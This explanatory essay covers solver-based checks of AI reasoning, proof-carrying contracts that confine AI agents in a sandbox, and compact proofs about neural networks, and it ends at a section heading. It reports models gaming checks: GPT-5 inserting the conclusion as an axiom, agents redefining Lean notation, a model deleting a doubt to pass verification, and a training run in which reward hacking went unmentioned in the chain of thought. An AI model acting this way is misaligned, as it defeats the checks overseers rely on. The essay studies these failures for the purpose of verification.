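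On several logical reasoning benchmarks, every answer that passed this filter was correct. Like Gordon and Matskevich's restricted English, the method gives the reader a record of how each sentence got its meaning. But it can't determine which of two legitimate meanings the writer intended, and its logic has no arithmetic, so it could not calculate with the five-hour limit in the refund policy.

### How much of the assurance is provable

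When Automated Reasoning checks return VALID, the solver has proved that if the rules, the translation and the customer's facts are right, the translated claim follows. "Provable" is a fair description of that step. In its launch notice, Amazon applies the word to the detection of hallucinations, which also depends on language models translating correctly. Amazon has only test results to show that they do, and it acknowledges in its more careful documentation that the translation "may contain errors".

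Lean users face the same gap between prose and formal text, as the mismatches in OpenAI's papers showed. However, mathematicians can take as long as they like to check the formal statement of a famous theorem, and everyone else can rely on one careful check. A company can similarly review its refund rules once and use them thousands of times. But the software translates each conversation in 5 to 15 seconds, and usually nobody reads the translation.

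The airline could let the customer check that translation. Before promising a refund, its software could use fixed templates to state the premises in English: "Your flight left six hours late, and you did not take it." Students using LeanSide caught most unfaithful translations of their own proofs in this way, and a customer has only two short facts to check. The airline could also avoid the second translation by asking on a form whether the customer took the flight and looking up the delay in its own records. The solver would then work from facts that no language model had interpreted. But a form can't handle questions its designers didn't foresee, and answering those is a large part of the reason for having a chatbot.

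## Checking a model's written reasoning step by step

Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answer against a company's rules, but not how the chatbot reached it. Most language models now write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Its steps can be wrong even when the answer is right, so several teams have tried to check each step with a solver. A chain that passes may convince readers that the answer is correct. They may also hope it explains why the model gave that answer, but whether it does is much harder to check.

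### How VeriCoT checks a step

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, present a system that treats a chain of thought somewhat like a proof. Most of them work at AWS. VeriCoT keeps a list of the statements it has accepted so far and takes the steps in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. It reuses the terms from earlier steps and adds new ones where necessary. If it still fails after several attempts, VeriCoT reports the step as untranslatable.
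2. The solver Z3 tests whether the accepted statements contradict the formula. If they do, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. If they don't, Z3 tests whether the formula follows from them. If it does, VeriCoT accepts the step.
4. If it doesn't, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, in any source document and in common sense. Z3 discards premises that contradict the accepted statements and tests whether the step follows once the rest are added. If it doesn't, VeriCoT reports the step as ungrounded.

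A chain of reasoning passes only if every step follows. A language model can also judge whether each added premise comes from the source or is acceptable as common sense.

Feng and colleagues work through the question of whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document states that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

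| Step in the chain of thought | Formula, simplified | Premise that VeriCoT adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | `birthYear(charlie) = 2005`, `LivesWith(charlie, bob)`, `Parent(bob, charlie)` | The same facts, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | `age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18` | Nobody's age is more than the current year minus their birth year (common sense) |
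| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | For every x, if `age(x, 2023) ≤ 18` and x lives with a parent, then `Qualifies(x)` | The same rule for anyone under 21, from the document |
| So Charlie qualifies in 2023. | `Qualifies(charlie)` | None |

The model never wrote down the premise about ages and birth years. VeriCoT makes it explicit, so a reader can accept or reject it. If the second step had put Charlie at 15 or younger, that premise would not have supported it, and the step would be ungrounded. (Feng and colleagues call this case a contradiction, but someone who is at most 18 may well be 15.)

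The search for premises can also make an invalid step pass. Suppose the model had written that Charlie *is* 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow, because he may not have had his birthday yet. But a language model searching for the missing premise could easily propose that a person's age is the current year minus their birth year. The step would then follow from a premise that is false for most people during part of the year. Z3 would not flag the premise, because nothing in the list contradicts it, so only the language model acting as judge could reject it.

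The last formula is itself flawed because it leaves out the year. If the conversation moved on to 2030, when Charlie turns 25, `Qualifies(charlie)` would still be on the list of accepted statements. The omission doesn't affect this argument, but a solver can't detect omissions of this kind.

### How many chains pass, and what passing predicts

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. ProofWriter consists of small made-up worlds with explicit facts and rules, BioASQ asks biomedical questions about research abstracts, and SARA, part of the LegalBench collection, concerns US tax law. The last column of this table follows from the figures they report:

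| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers when the chain passed | Correct answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (400) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (340) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (367) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing the check is a strong sign of a correct answer on ProofWriter, where the question supplies nearly everything the argument needs. On the biomedical and legal questions, where people would most want a check, the difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, and most chains don't pass.

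Nearly all the chains that pass depend on premises the system adds. When Feng and colleagues turned off the step that adds them, only 0.6% to 3.3% of chains passed. A language model acting as judge found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the questions, so some of the added premises are probably bad.

Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the model correctly concluded that the mouse visits the rabbit. But its reasoning included the claim that the only animal that eats another is the mouse, which eats the tiger, although the puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT correctly flagged this claim, even though the conclusion didn't depend on it.

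A failure on a tax question is more troubling. The model had to decide whether a section of the law applied to Alice, who had paid Bob for farm work. One of its steps mentioned that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT could not translate this because its logic has no way to express that something might be true. When the model received the error report, it deleted the sentence, and the reasoning passed the check. Feng and colleagues present this as a success, since the argument didn't need the sentence. But the verified version no longer mentions the doubt, which someone relying on the answer might want to know about.

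Error reports of this kind raised the share of chains that VeriCoT could verify to 60% on ProofWriter, 33% on BioASQ and 25% on SARA. The accuracy of the model's answers changed by less than two percentage points on each.

### Checking during the reasoning

VeriCoT checks the reasoning only after the model has finished, when one bad step may already have led to others. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as soon as the model has written it. The model must divide every step into the facts it uses, any assumptions it would otherwise leave unstated, and the conclusion, so all the premises should already be written down. LogicTrack then scores the step using a language model's assessment of the premises and the solver's check of whether the conclusion follows. If the score is too low, the model receives the reasons and tries again from that point.

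Hu and colleagues tested seven fairly small models on eight sets of questions. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of questions with a correct answer and a fully verified chain rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. Part of that gain follows from the method, since LogicTrack keeps asking for new steps when the solver rejects the old ones. The rise in overall accuracy, from 70.7% to 78.5%, is better evidence that the feedback helped. Other models gained less. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy hardly changed, and 55% of its steps still failed the check on average. On the tax questions, the share that failed rose from 55% to 68%.

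A reasoning chain that LogicTrack has supervised may still contain failed steps, because after two unsuccessful attempts to replace a step, the system accepts the best-scoring version so that the model can continue. A step whose formula remains malformed gets no credit from the solver, and one that the solver can't decide gets partial credit. LogicTrack also depends on written steps, so it had nothing to translate when Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of science questions without writing any.

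Hu and colleagues also trained models on the corrected chains to teach them to notice and retract bad steps without a solver. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered an average of 68% of questions correctly across the eight sets, up from 55%. But 43% of its steps failed the check, about the same as before.

### Reasoning as a typed program

Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, starts from the principle behind Lean, that a proof is an expression with a type. In Perrier's system GPT-5 solves an arithmetic problem by writing a short program in which every number has a unit. One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 single fruit. The program amounts to this:

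```
v1 = 6  count
v2 = 20 count
v3 = 67 count
t1 = v1 × v2 = 120 count
t2 = t1 + v3 = 187 count
```

Software checks that each operation has inputs of the right type and that a path leads from the numbers in the question to the answer. It would reject a program that added dollars to raspberries. GPT-5 wrote three programs for each question, and the system took the most common answer among the programs that passed these checks.

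On 199 school-level word problems, this gave the right answer 69.8% of the time, against 19.6% when GPT-5 had to answer without any reasoning. That gap includes the benefit of reasoning as well as that of the type checks. Removing only the type checks reduced accuracy to 41.2%, and that drop is a fairer measure of what they add. Of the programs that passed, 87% had the right answer, or 92% under stricter rules.

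These types are much weaker than Lean's. In Lean, the type of a proof is the whole claim, while here the type is only "a count". A program that added 6, 20 and 67 to get 93 raspberries would satisfy the rule about units, because all three numbers are counts. The checks can filter out some faulty programs, but they can't show that a program answers the question.

Perrier's types cover only arithmetic, and even there he estimates that at most 40% to 60% of the reasoning can be completely typed. He suggests that much of the rest relies on implicit steps and leaps of common sense.

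### Do models cheat when they write the premises?

A model that formalizes an everyday argument has no library like Mathlib to draw on, so it has to invent the vocabulary and axioms as well as the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models abuse this freedom. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were given 303 logic problems in English and asked to state the premises as axioms in Lean, then prove the conclusion, refute it or report that neither was possible.

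Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the axioms and the proof together. Even when told to prove a wrong answer, a model usually reported failure. When the models were free to choose their answer, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right.

Splitting the work into two stages changed the result. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement, then received them back with an instruction to supply the proof and change nothing else. In the second stage, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the text in the second stage, but it had sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first.

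One problem shows both faults. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. To connect them, the proof needs a rule that whoever won the most medals in the host city also won the most at the games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "Uncertain", so the bogus proof did not mislead anyone. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise about Tokyo as if it were the conclusion. It wrote in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but still answered "True".

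Lean accepts both proofs. A program can find GPT-5's extra axiom by comparing the files from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's files match, so someone has to compare its axioms with the English to find the fault. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed it. VeriCoT could have the same problem, because it also uses one language model to supply premises that make a step follow and another to reject bad ones.

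### From the solver's verdict to the reader

A language model usually reports the solver's verdict to the reader, and it can misreport a correct one. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, gave five open models a logical formula and the solver's verified verdict, and asked them to report the result. Under neutral conditions, one model contradicted the solver in 4 of 240 cases and the other four never did. When the accompanying material contained misleading text, the models contradicted the solver in 61% of trials. Warning the models about such text in the prompt reduced this to 14%.

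In more than half of the failures, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Software that only looked for the right verdict would have approved these answers. Huang and Deng tested no frontier models, which may be harder to mislead, but their remedy works the same way for any model: ordinary software states the conclusion instead of the language model. An airline could print "A refund is due" directly from the solver's result and have the chatbot write only the surrounding text. This works for yes-or-no questions, though a long explanation has no such fixed wording.

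### A valid argument may not be the real reason

If researchers solved all of these problems, and a solver confirmed every step of a faithful translation from premises the reader accepts, that would be enough to establish a theorem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as good if Claude had found it by accident, because anyone could check that the conclusion follows.

When a bank's AI system tells an applicant "I turned you down because your income is too low", it is also describing what led to the decision. A solver can confirm that the bank's rules require a refusal at that income. But the system might have reacted to the applicant's postcode and composed an equally valid argument about income afterwards. *Causal faithfulness* means that the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer. Like the sincerity of an `inform` message, it depends on the sender's internal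 state, so checking the message alone cannot establish it.

A valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion, whatever caused the model to write it. For many questions, the cause therefore doesn't matter. For example, if Charlie meets the conditions for benefits, he qualifies, however the model arrived at that answer.

Advice is different because its quality also depends on what the adviser left out. A model might recommend a drug because it lowers blood pressure and the patient's blood pressure is high. Both statements could be true and support the conclusion that the drug will help. But a patient who learned that the model favours the drug's manufacturer would still want to ask about cheaper or safer alternatives. A solver checking the argument would find no error, since every step is correct.

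Knowing the real reason also helps people predict what a system will do next. If the bank's system reacts to postcodes, it will probably turn down other people from the same area, with a different valid argument for each.

There is good evidence that the reasons models give for their answers are not always the real ones. Huang and Deng summarize several earlier experiments. In one, researchers worded prompts to push models towards a wrong answer, and the models justified that answer without mentioning the push. In another, researchers cut short or corrupted a chain of thought, and the models often gave the same answer anyway. A third found that when some kinds of hint caused reasoning models to give an answer, the models acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time.

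A step checker would catch some of these rationalizations. A model that defends a wrong answer usually has to include a false or unsupported step, which VeriCoT may flag. But a model can also give a flawless argument for a right or debatable answer, even if that argument played no part in producing the answer.

Perrier describes a well-typed program as a certificate of "computational faithfulness", which suggests more than his experiment supports. His evidence is that in 81% of the accepted runs, at least half of the program's operations matched the model's prose reasoning. This measure compares two texts written by the same model, and Perrier concedes that the reasoning in his experiments may not be what drives the model.

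### When training changes what the model writes

Google has described a case in which training made a model's chain of thought less informative. The case involved *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google analysed an existing small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

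According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was disappearing. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the 61% decline.

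This was one small run, and when it ended, almost two-thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its written reasoning. The reasoning was still worth reading, but it had become a less reliable record of what the model was doing.

The result bears on step checkers because their designers also use them in training. Feng and colleagues trained a model to prefer chains that VeriCoT had verified, and Hu and colleagues trained on chains that LogicTrack had corrected. Like the pressure in Google's run, a reward for valid steps favours text that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. The two may still act differently, and nobody has shown that the reward does the same damage. Even without training, a single error report was enough for one model to drop its doubt about jurisdiction.

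Developers could reduce this risk by leaving the chain of thought alone and asking the model for a separate argument to check. Readers would judge that argument on its premises and steps, like a proof, rather than treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. The chain of thought would remain available as evidence of that process. In the Olympics problem, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought revealed a choice that nobody could have found in the Lean files alone.

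Causal faithfulness needs a different kind of test. To find out whether income decided a loan application, an auditor can change the income, then the postcode, and see which change alters the decision. This test requires access to the system and covers only the cases the auditor tries. A proof covering every case would have to describe the calculations inside the network, because the model's text doesn't contain them.

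## Proof-carrying contracts: commitments by AI agents that a program can check

When an AI system acts for someone, that person may care less about its reasons than about what it does. For example, a family that lets a travel agency's AI agent spend their money wants the agent to stay within their budget. Payments and bookings go through software, so the family can insist on software that runs an action only after checking a proof that the action complies with the agreement.

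### Code that arrives with a proof

The method comes from work on operating systems in the 1990s. An application may want to filter the data arriving from a network. The filter is fastest if it runs inside the core of the operating system, but a faulty or malicious filter could do a lot of damage there. George Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes how the system can run such code without trusting whoever wrote it:

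1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which specifies what the code may do, such as which parts of memory it may read or change.
2. The sender applies a fixed procedure to the program to compute a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The sender proves the statement and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The recipient computes the statement again from the program it received and checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the program can run as often as needed without further checks.

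*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives the example of a table entry with a tag and a data word. The policy always lets a program read the tag, but lets it change the data only if the tag is not 0. If a program changes the data without checking the tag, the computed statement is that changing the data is always allowed, which doesn't follow from the policy. If the program checks the tag first, the statement is "if the tag is not 0, changing the data is allowed", which does follow.

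Anyone who tampers with the program also changes the statement. The old proof then fails, unless it also proves the altered program safe.

Each of Necula and Lee's network filters needed its proof checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. According to Necula, the filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory use at run time. A simple program could find the proofs automatically, but these filters contained no loops. Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of generating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. AI models that write proofs have made that obstacle much smaller.

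### What the parties sign

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the idea to the individual actions of an AI agent. In the main example of their system, PC2, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent. The two sides sign a contract with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000 in total, including fees.
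- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also has a goal, which is confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. Reaching it releases a separate €300 to the agency. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

To make this checkable, the parties agree on a *state*, a list of the facts the contract can refer to. One of these is `spent`, the total committed so far, and the budget clause becomes `spent ≤ 2000`. The parties also agree on the tools the agent may use and a model of each tool. The model describes every state that could arise while the tool runs, including states that result from changes the tool doesn't cause.

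No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so when the parties sign the contract, they choose an AI model and a prompt. This "expert" rates hotels from photos and reviews, and its recorded rating counts as the truth under the contract.

### From a clause to a proof

Before the agent can use a tool, it must prove a statement called an *obligation*. Leaving aside delays, the obligation for a tool T, an input i and the information v that the agent can see is:

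```
For every active state s that fits v and satisfies the clauses:
  (1) the model of T allows at least one state s′ for input i, and
  (2) every state s′ that the model allows satisfies the clauses.
```

The agent may not know the whole state, so its proof has to cover every state that fits what it can see. Part 1 rules out a model that allows no states for some call, because part 2 would then be true automatically, much as the empty list counted as sorted.

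Suppose the agent has spent nothing and wants to book the Hotel Aurora for the first night, for up to €900. In a simplified Lean version, this is part 2 of the obligation for the budget clause, with its proof:

```lean
def WithinBudget (spent : Nat) : Prop := spent ≤ 2000

def Book (amount before after : Nat) : Prop :=
  after = before ∨ after = before + amount

theorem aurora : ∀ after, Book 900 0 after → WithinBudget after := by
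  intro after h
  unfold Book at h
  unfold WithinBudget
  omega
```

`WithinBudget` is the clause. `Book` is the model of the booking tool, in which the total either stays the same or rises by the amount of the booking (`∨` means "or"). The theorem states that every total that could result from a €900 booking, starting from 0, is within the budget. The last four lines are the proof, which unfolds the definitions and then uses `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. If the agent then tried to book a second night for €1,200, it would have to prove that 2,100 is at most 2,000, and no proof of that exists.

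Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a session in which the agent would like to book the Hotel Belvedere because it pays the agency a commission:

| Request | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere for €260 | It has no rating yet | Rejected |
| Rate the Belvedere | The clauses allow ratings | The expert's rating is 5 |
| Rate the Belvedere again | The first rating is on record | Still 5 |
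| Book the Aurora for up to €900 | Its rating is 8, and €900 is within the budget | Booked |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | The address is not the consulate's | Rejected |
| Collect the €300 | The visa is still pending | Rejected |
| Collect the €300 after all bookings and the visa | The goal holds | Paid |

The check doesn't detect the commission or the fraudulent email, but it would still reject those calls, because they break a clause whatever the agent's reasons. If the Belvedere's rating were 7, however, the agent could book it for the commission even if a better hotel cost less.

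A fixed limit of €600 per night would be a simpler safeguard and would also keep the total below €2,000. But it would reject a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, although these total only €1,900. PC2 allows any combination that the agent can prove acceptable. Ciliberto and colleagues show that no safe rule based on the same models and information could allow a call whose obligation is false. The clauses can also be too complex for a solver to handle, because PC2 only checks a proof, whereas Amazon's checks of chatbot answers must search for one.

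### What the Airlock does

A program called the Airlock checks the proofs. The agent runs inside it, in a sandbox, and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. The Airlock also holds the passport and the €300. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation, a hardware feature that identifies the software running on a distant machine, to confirm that the Airlock is the program they agreed on.

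The Airlock reads the current state and shows the agent the part it may see. When the agent requests a tool call and supplies a proof, the Airlock works out the obligation from the contract and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the call runs. Otherwise the call does not run, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

The Airlock writes the obligation itself, which matters because an agent could otherwise choose a statement that was easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a similar case, in which AI agents using a system for submitting Lean proofs changed the notation so that the text of the required statement meant something trivial.

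The situation can change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine that checks the deadline and closes the contract if necessary, so each proof must hold for every state that could arise within a stated number of runs. If the agent takes longer, its request expires.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The contract can start only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every accepted call and control step preserves them. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything that can happen, and that the Airlock runs as specified. A kernel bug like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would violate the first assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several kernels to accept each proof.

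This guarantee covers what the agent must not do, but it can't make an idle agent book a hotel. When researchers in the 1990s defined messages by public commitments, they relied on penalties for agents that broke their promises. The Airlock can prevent a forbidden payment, but it can only enforce a promise to arrange a trip by making the agent's pay depend on it. If the agent does nothing for 30 days, the family gets its €300 back but has no trip.

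The guarantee also doesn't protect people outside the contract. Two companies could use an Airlock to hold their agents to a price-fixing agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforceable commitments can support harmful coordination and suggest that some contracts might need outside approval.

### Lean and the work left to AI

PC2 could use Rocq or Isabelle instead of Lean. Ciliberto and colleagues chose Lean because it is also a programming language, so the contracts, proofs and Airlock can share one environment. Lean also has a large library and tactics that handle routine arithmetic, and many AI systems have been trained to write proofs in it. An agent can write its own proofs or pass the work to one of these systems. Neither has to be trustworthy, because the Airlock checks the proofs.

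AI could also help write the contract, although a proof checker offers less protection at that stage. If a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, an agent could satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues propose "formalizer" agents that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for such gaps before anyone signs. The parties would still have to recognize that something was wrong, and people who judge formal specifications tend to approve too many.

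The paper includes definitions and proofs checked in Lean but reports no experiments, and its travel session is only an illustration. No one therefore knows how often agents would find their proofs in time, how much this would cost, or how often the contracts would miss what people wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend measuring all three. Because an Airlock that rejected every request would have a perfect safety record, they also recommend measuring how many tasks are completed.

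*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a related prototype for a narrower task, in which untrusted agents repair the pipelines that process a company's data, under correctness checks inspired by proof-carrying code. The prototype shows that people can build this kind of arrangement, but it doesn't test contracts between parties with different interests.

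### When the records don't match the world

The Airlock's proofs are about its records, while the family cares about its bank account. Suppose the Airlock added a payment to `spent` only when a receipt arrived. The agent could order three payments of €900 before the first receipt, and each would seem to fit the budget, although the total is €2,700. The payment tool that Ciliberto and colleagues describe therefore records the maximum amount before it sends the payment instruction. For every payment, the following should hold:

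```
amount charged ≤ limit set by the payment provider ≤ amount in the Airlock's records
```

If so, and the recorded amounts add up to at most €2,000, the family can't pay more than that. The second inequality depends mainly on the Airlock's program, which people can verify, but the first depends on the payment provider, which might allow a charge above its own limit.

Bookings have the same weakness. A digital signature can show that a booking service sent a confirmation, but not that the hotel will keep the room. If the hotel gives the room to someone else, the agent may still be able to collect the €300. The check in Amazon's service accepts the customer's account of the facts, whereas a proof-carrying contract can at least specify whose account to accept. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties list every such assumption before they sign, with the evidence for it, who is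 responsible and what happens if it fails. The family no longer has to trust the travel agent, but it still has to trust the payment provider, the hotel and whoever wrote the tool models.

### Terms that resist definition

Amounts, recipients and dates are fairly easy to record, but many ordinary contracts also require things like "reasonable effort". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why such terms cause trouble. He observes that law has to work mainly through general rules about classes of people, acts and things, so people must be able to recognize which cases belong to each class.

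Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. As Bix (1991) explains, Hart thought such rules have a core of plain meaning, but applying them often depends on what a general term covers. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is debatable whether a child's toy car is one. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges *open texture*.

Lon Fuller went further, arguing that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the ban on vehicles was meant to exclude it.

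Suppose the travel contract required a reasonable effort to find a good price. The parties could define this as comparing five hotels before booking, which the Airlock could check. But the agent could satisfy the definition by comparing five hotels it knew were expensive. An honest agent that found an excellent offer at the second hotel would still have to look at three more.

Even the budget clause raises such questions. In Lean, `spent ≤ 2000` is either true or false for any value of `spent`. But whether a refundable deposit counts as spending depends on the contract's definition, and the family may have assumed a different one.

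One reply is that the parties can contract only on what they can define and leave everything else to trust, reputation or the courts. Ciliberto and colleagues describe precise language as "the price of enforcement". A city that bans vehicles has to deal with whatever people bring to the park, but a family and a travel agency can decide what their contract covers. They can also replace a vague term with a procedure, as they do when they accept the expert's rating instead of defining a good hotel. Someone could still manipulate that procedure, for example by writing a hotel description that appeals to the AI model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing experts on such cases and limiting repeated requests for a rating.

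This reply is convincing for payments, bookings and access to documents, where a few exact limits can prevent most of the serious harm. It is weaker for work such as medical or legal advice, where the client mainly wants good judgement. A contract could limit the adviser's fees and protect the client's files without covering the quality of the advice.

Exact terms also make exceptions harder. A judge can decide that the ban on vehicles doesn't apply to Fuller's truck. If a cancelled flight strands the family and the only available room would take the total to €2,020, the Airlock will reject the booking, even if the family is willing to pay. The contract could let the family raise the limit, but the parties would have to think of that before they signed.

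## Compact proofs: formal statements about what happens inside a neural network

The Airlock checks what an AI agent does without looking inside the agent. Other researchers have tried to prove claims about a neural network's calculations. A network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. The claim that a network gives the right answer for at least 95% of its possible inputs is therefore a mathematical claim, like one about primes. This claim doesn't depend on anything the network writes about itself, so the question of causal faithfulness doesn't arise.

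If the number of possible inputs is finite, running the network on every input and counting the correct answers proves its exact accuracy. But this takes far too long for most networks and doesn't explain how the network works. A shorter proof has to rely on a pattern. In arithmetic, for example, a million multiplications would show that n(n + 1) is even for every n up to a million. The multiplications are unnecessary because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, which also explains the result.

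*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a test for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. Researchers who understand a network should be able to prove a minimum accuracy for it with much less calculation than running it on every input. A better explanation should make the proof shorter or bring the proven minimum closer to the true accuracy.

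### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read k numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. In the main experiment, k was 4 and each network had about 8,000 weights. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks all learned roughly the same method. A network gives each input number a share of its attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 50, 7, 48, then 50 gets about 12 times the share of 48, or roughly 92% of the total. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares, so its answer is 50.

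Each proof combines a calculation with a general theorem that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. A computer then runs the calculation on a particular network's weights. Gross and colleagues compare three main ways to construct such a proof. In the formulas below, v is the number of possible values (64) and d is the length of the network's internal vectors (32).

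The brute-force proof runs all vᵏ inputs, about 16.8 million of them.

A "cubic" proof considers only three different numbers at a time: the largest, the last, and one other. For the input 12, 50, 7, 48, it checks simpler inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 48 and 7, 50, 7, 48. Attention produces a weighted average, and an average can't be worse than the worst value in it, so if the network gets the simpler inputs right, it also gets the mixed one right. But the worst possible average gives the 50 no weight, so this argument is useless without limits on how attention can be distributed. Much of the proof goes into establishing those limits.

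A "sub-cubic" proof also uses the finding that the network's attention to a number rises with the number's size and hardly depends on which number comes last. It can then check a single worst case for all numbers well below the largest, instead of every combination of three numbers. If the network might fail that worst case, the proof counts every input the case covers as wrong.

| Proof | Cost grows in proportion to | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
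|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹ · k · d | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³ · k² | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v² · k² + v² · d | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Brute force soon becomes impossible because its formula has k in the exponent, so each additional input number multiplies the operations required by more than 64. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

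These guarantees are less secure than a theorem that Lean has checked. The paper proves its general theorems in ordinary mathematical prose, some only in outline, and leaves the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to future work.

### Does a better explanation give a better proof?

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 networks: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. They also required more knowledge of the network. The researchers measured this knowledge by counting the quantities that a proof still has to look up case by case, where a lower count means more knowledge. Brute force leaves about a billion of these and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000.

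The proofs that use the most understanding give the weakest guarantees because they compress the network the most, and compression loses detail. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, which suggests that the test still rewards accurate explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging such research, similarly credits compact proofs with rewarding both accuracy and simplicity.

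The guarantee also depends on the proof writer's skill. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible total of two quantities, which are 10 and 0 in case A and 0 and 10 in case B. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the lowest value of each quantity separately shows only that the total is at least 0. A mathematical trick that reduces this kind of loss raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 35% to 70%, while the number of unexplained quantities stayed about the same. A weak guarantee can therefore come from a poor explanation or a clumsy proof. Gross and colleagues see weak guarantees mainly as a sign of gaps in understanding, though they acknowledge that their proofs produced no fundamentally new insights.

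The test is more informative when it compares rival explanations of the same network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and predict the result of doing one after the other (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. For 45% of the networks they trained, they used their explanation to prove at least 95% accuracy, with a check that ran three times faster than brute force. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

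Their checking program doesn't rely on the explanation being true. It uses the explanation to build an idealized network, calculates the right answer's lead over the others in that network, and then calculates how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A false explanation makes the differences larger and the guarantee weaker, but it can't produce a guarantee above the true accuracy. An untrusted AI system could therefore write the explanation, much as an untrusted programmer could supply proof-carrying code.

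### Small errors that add up

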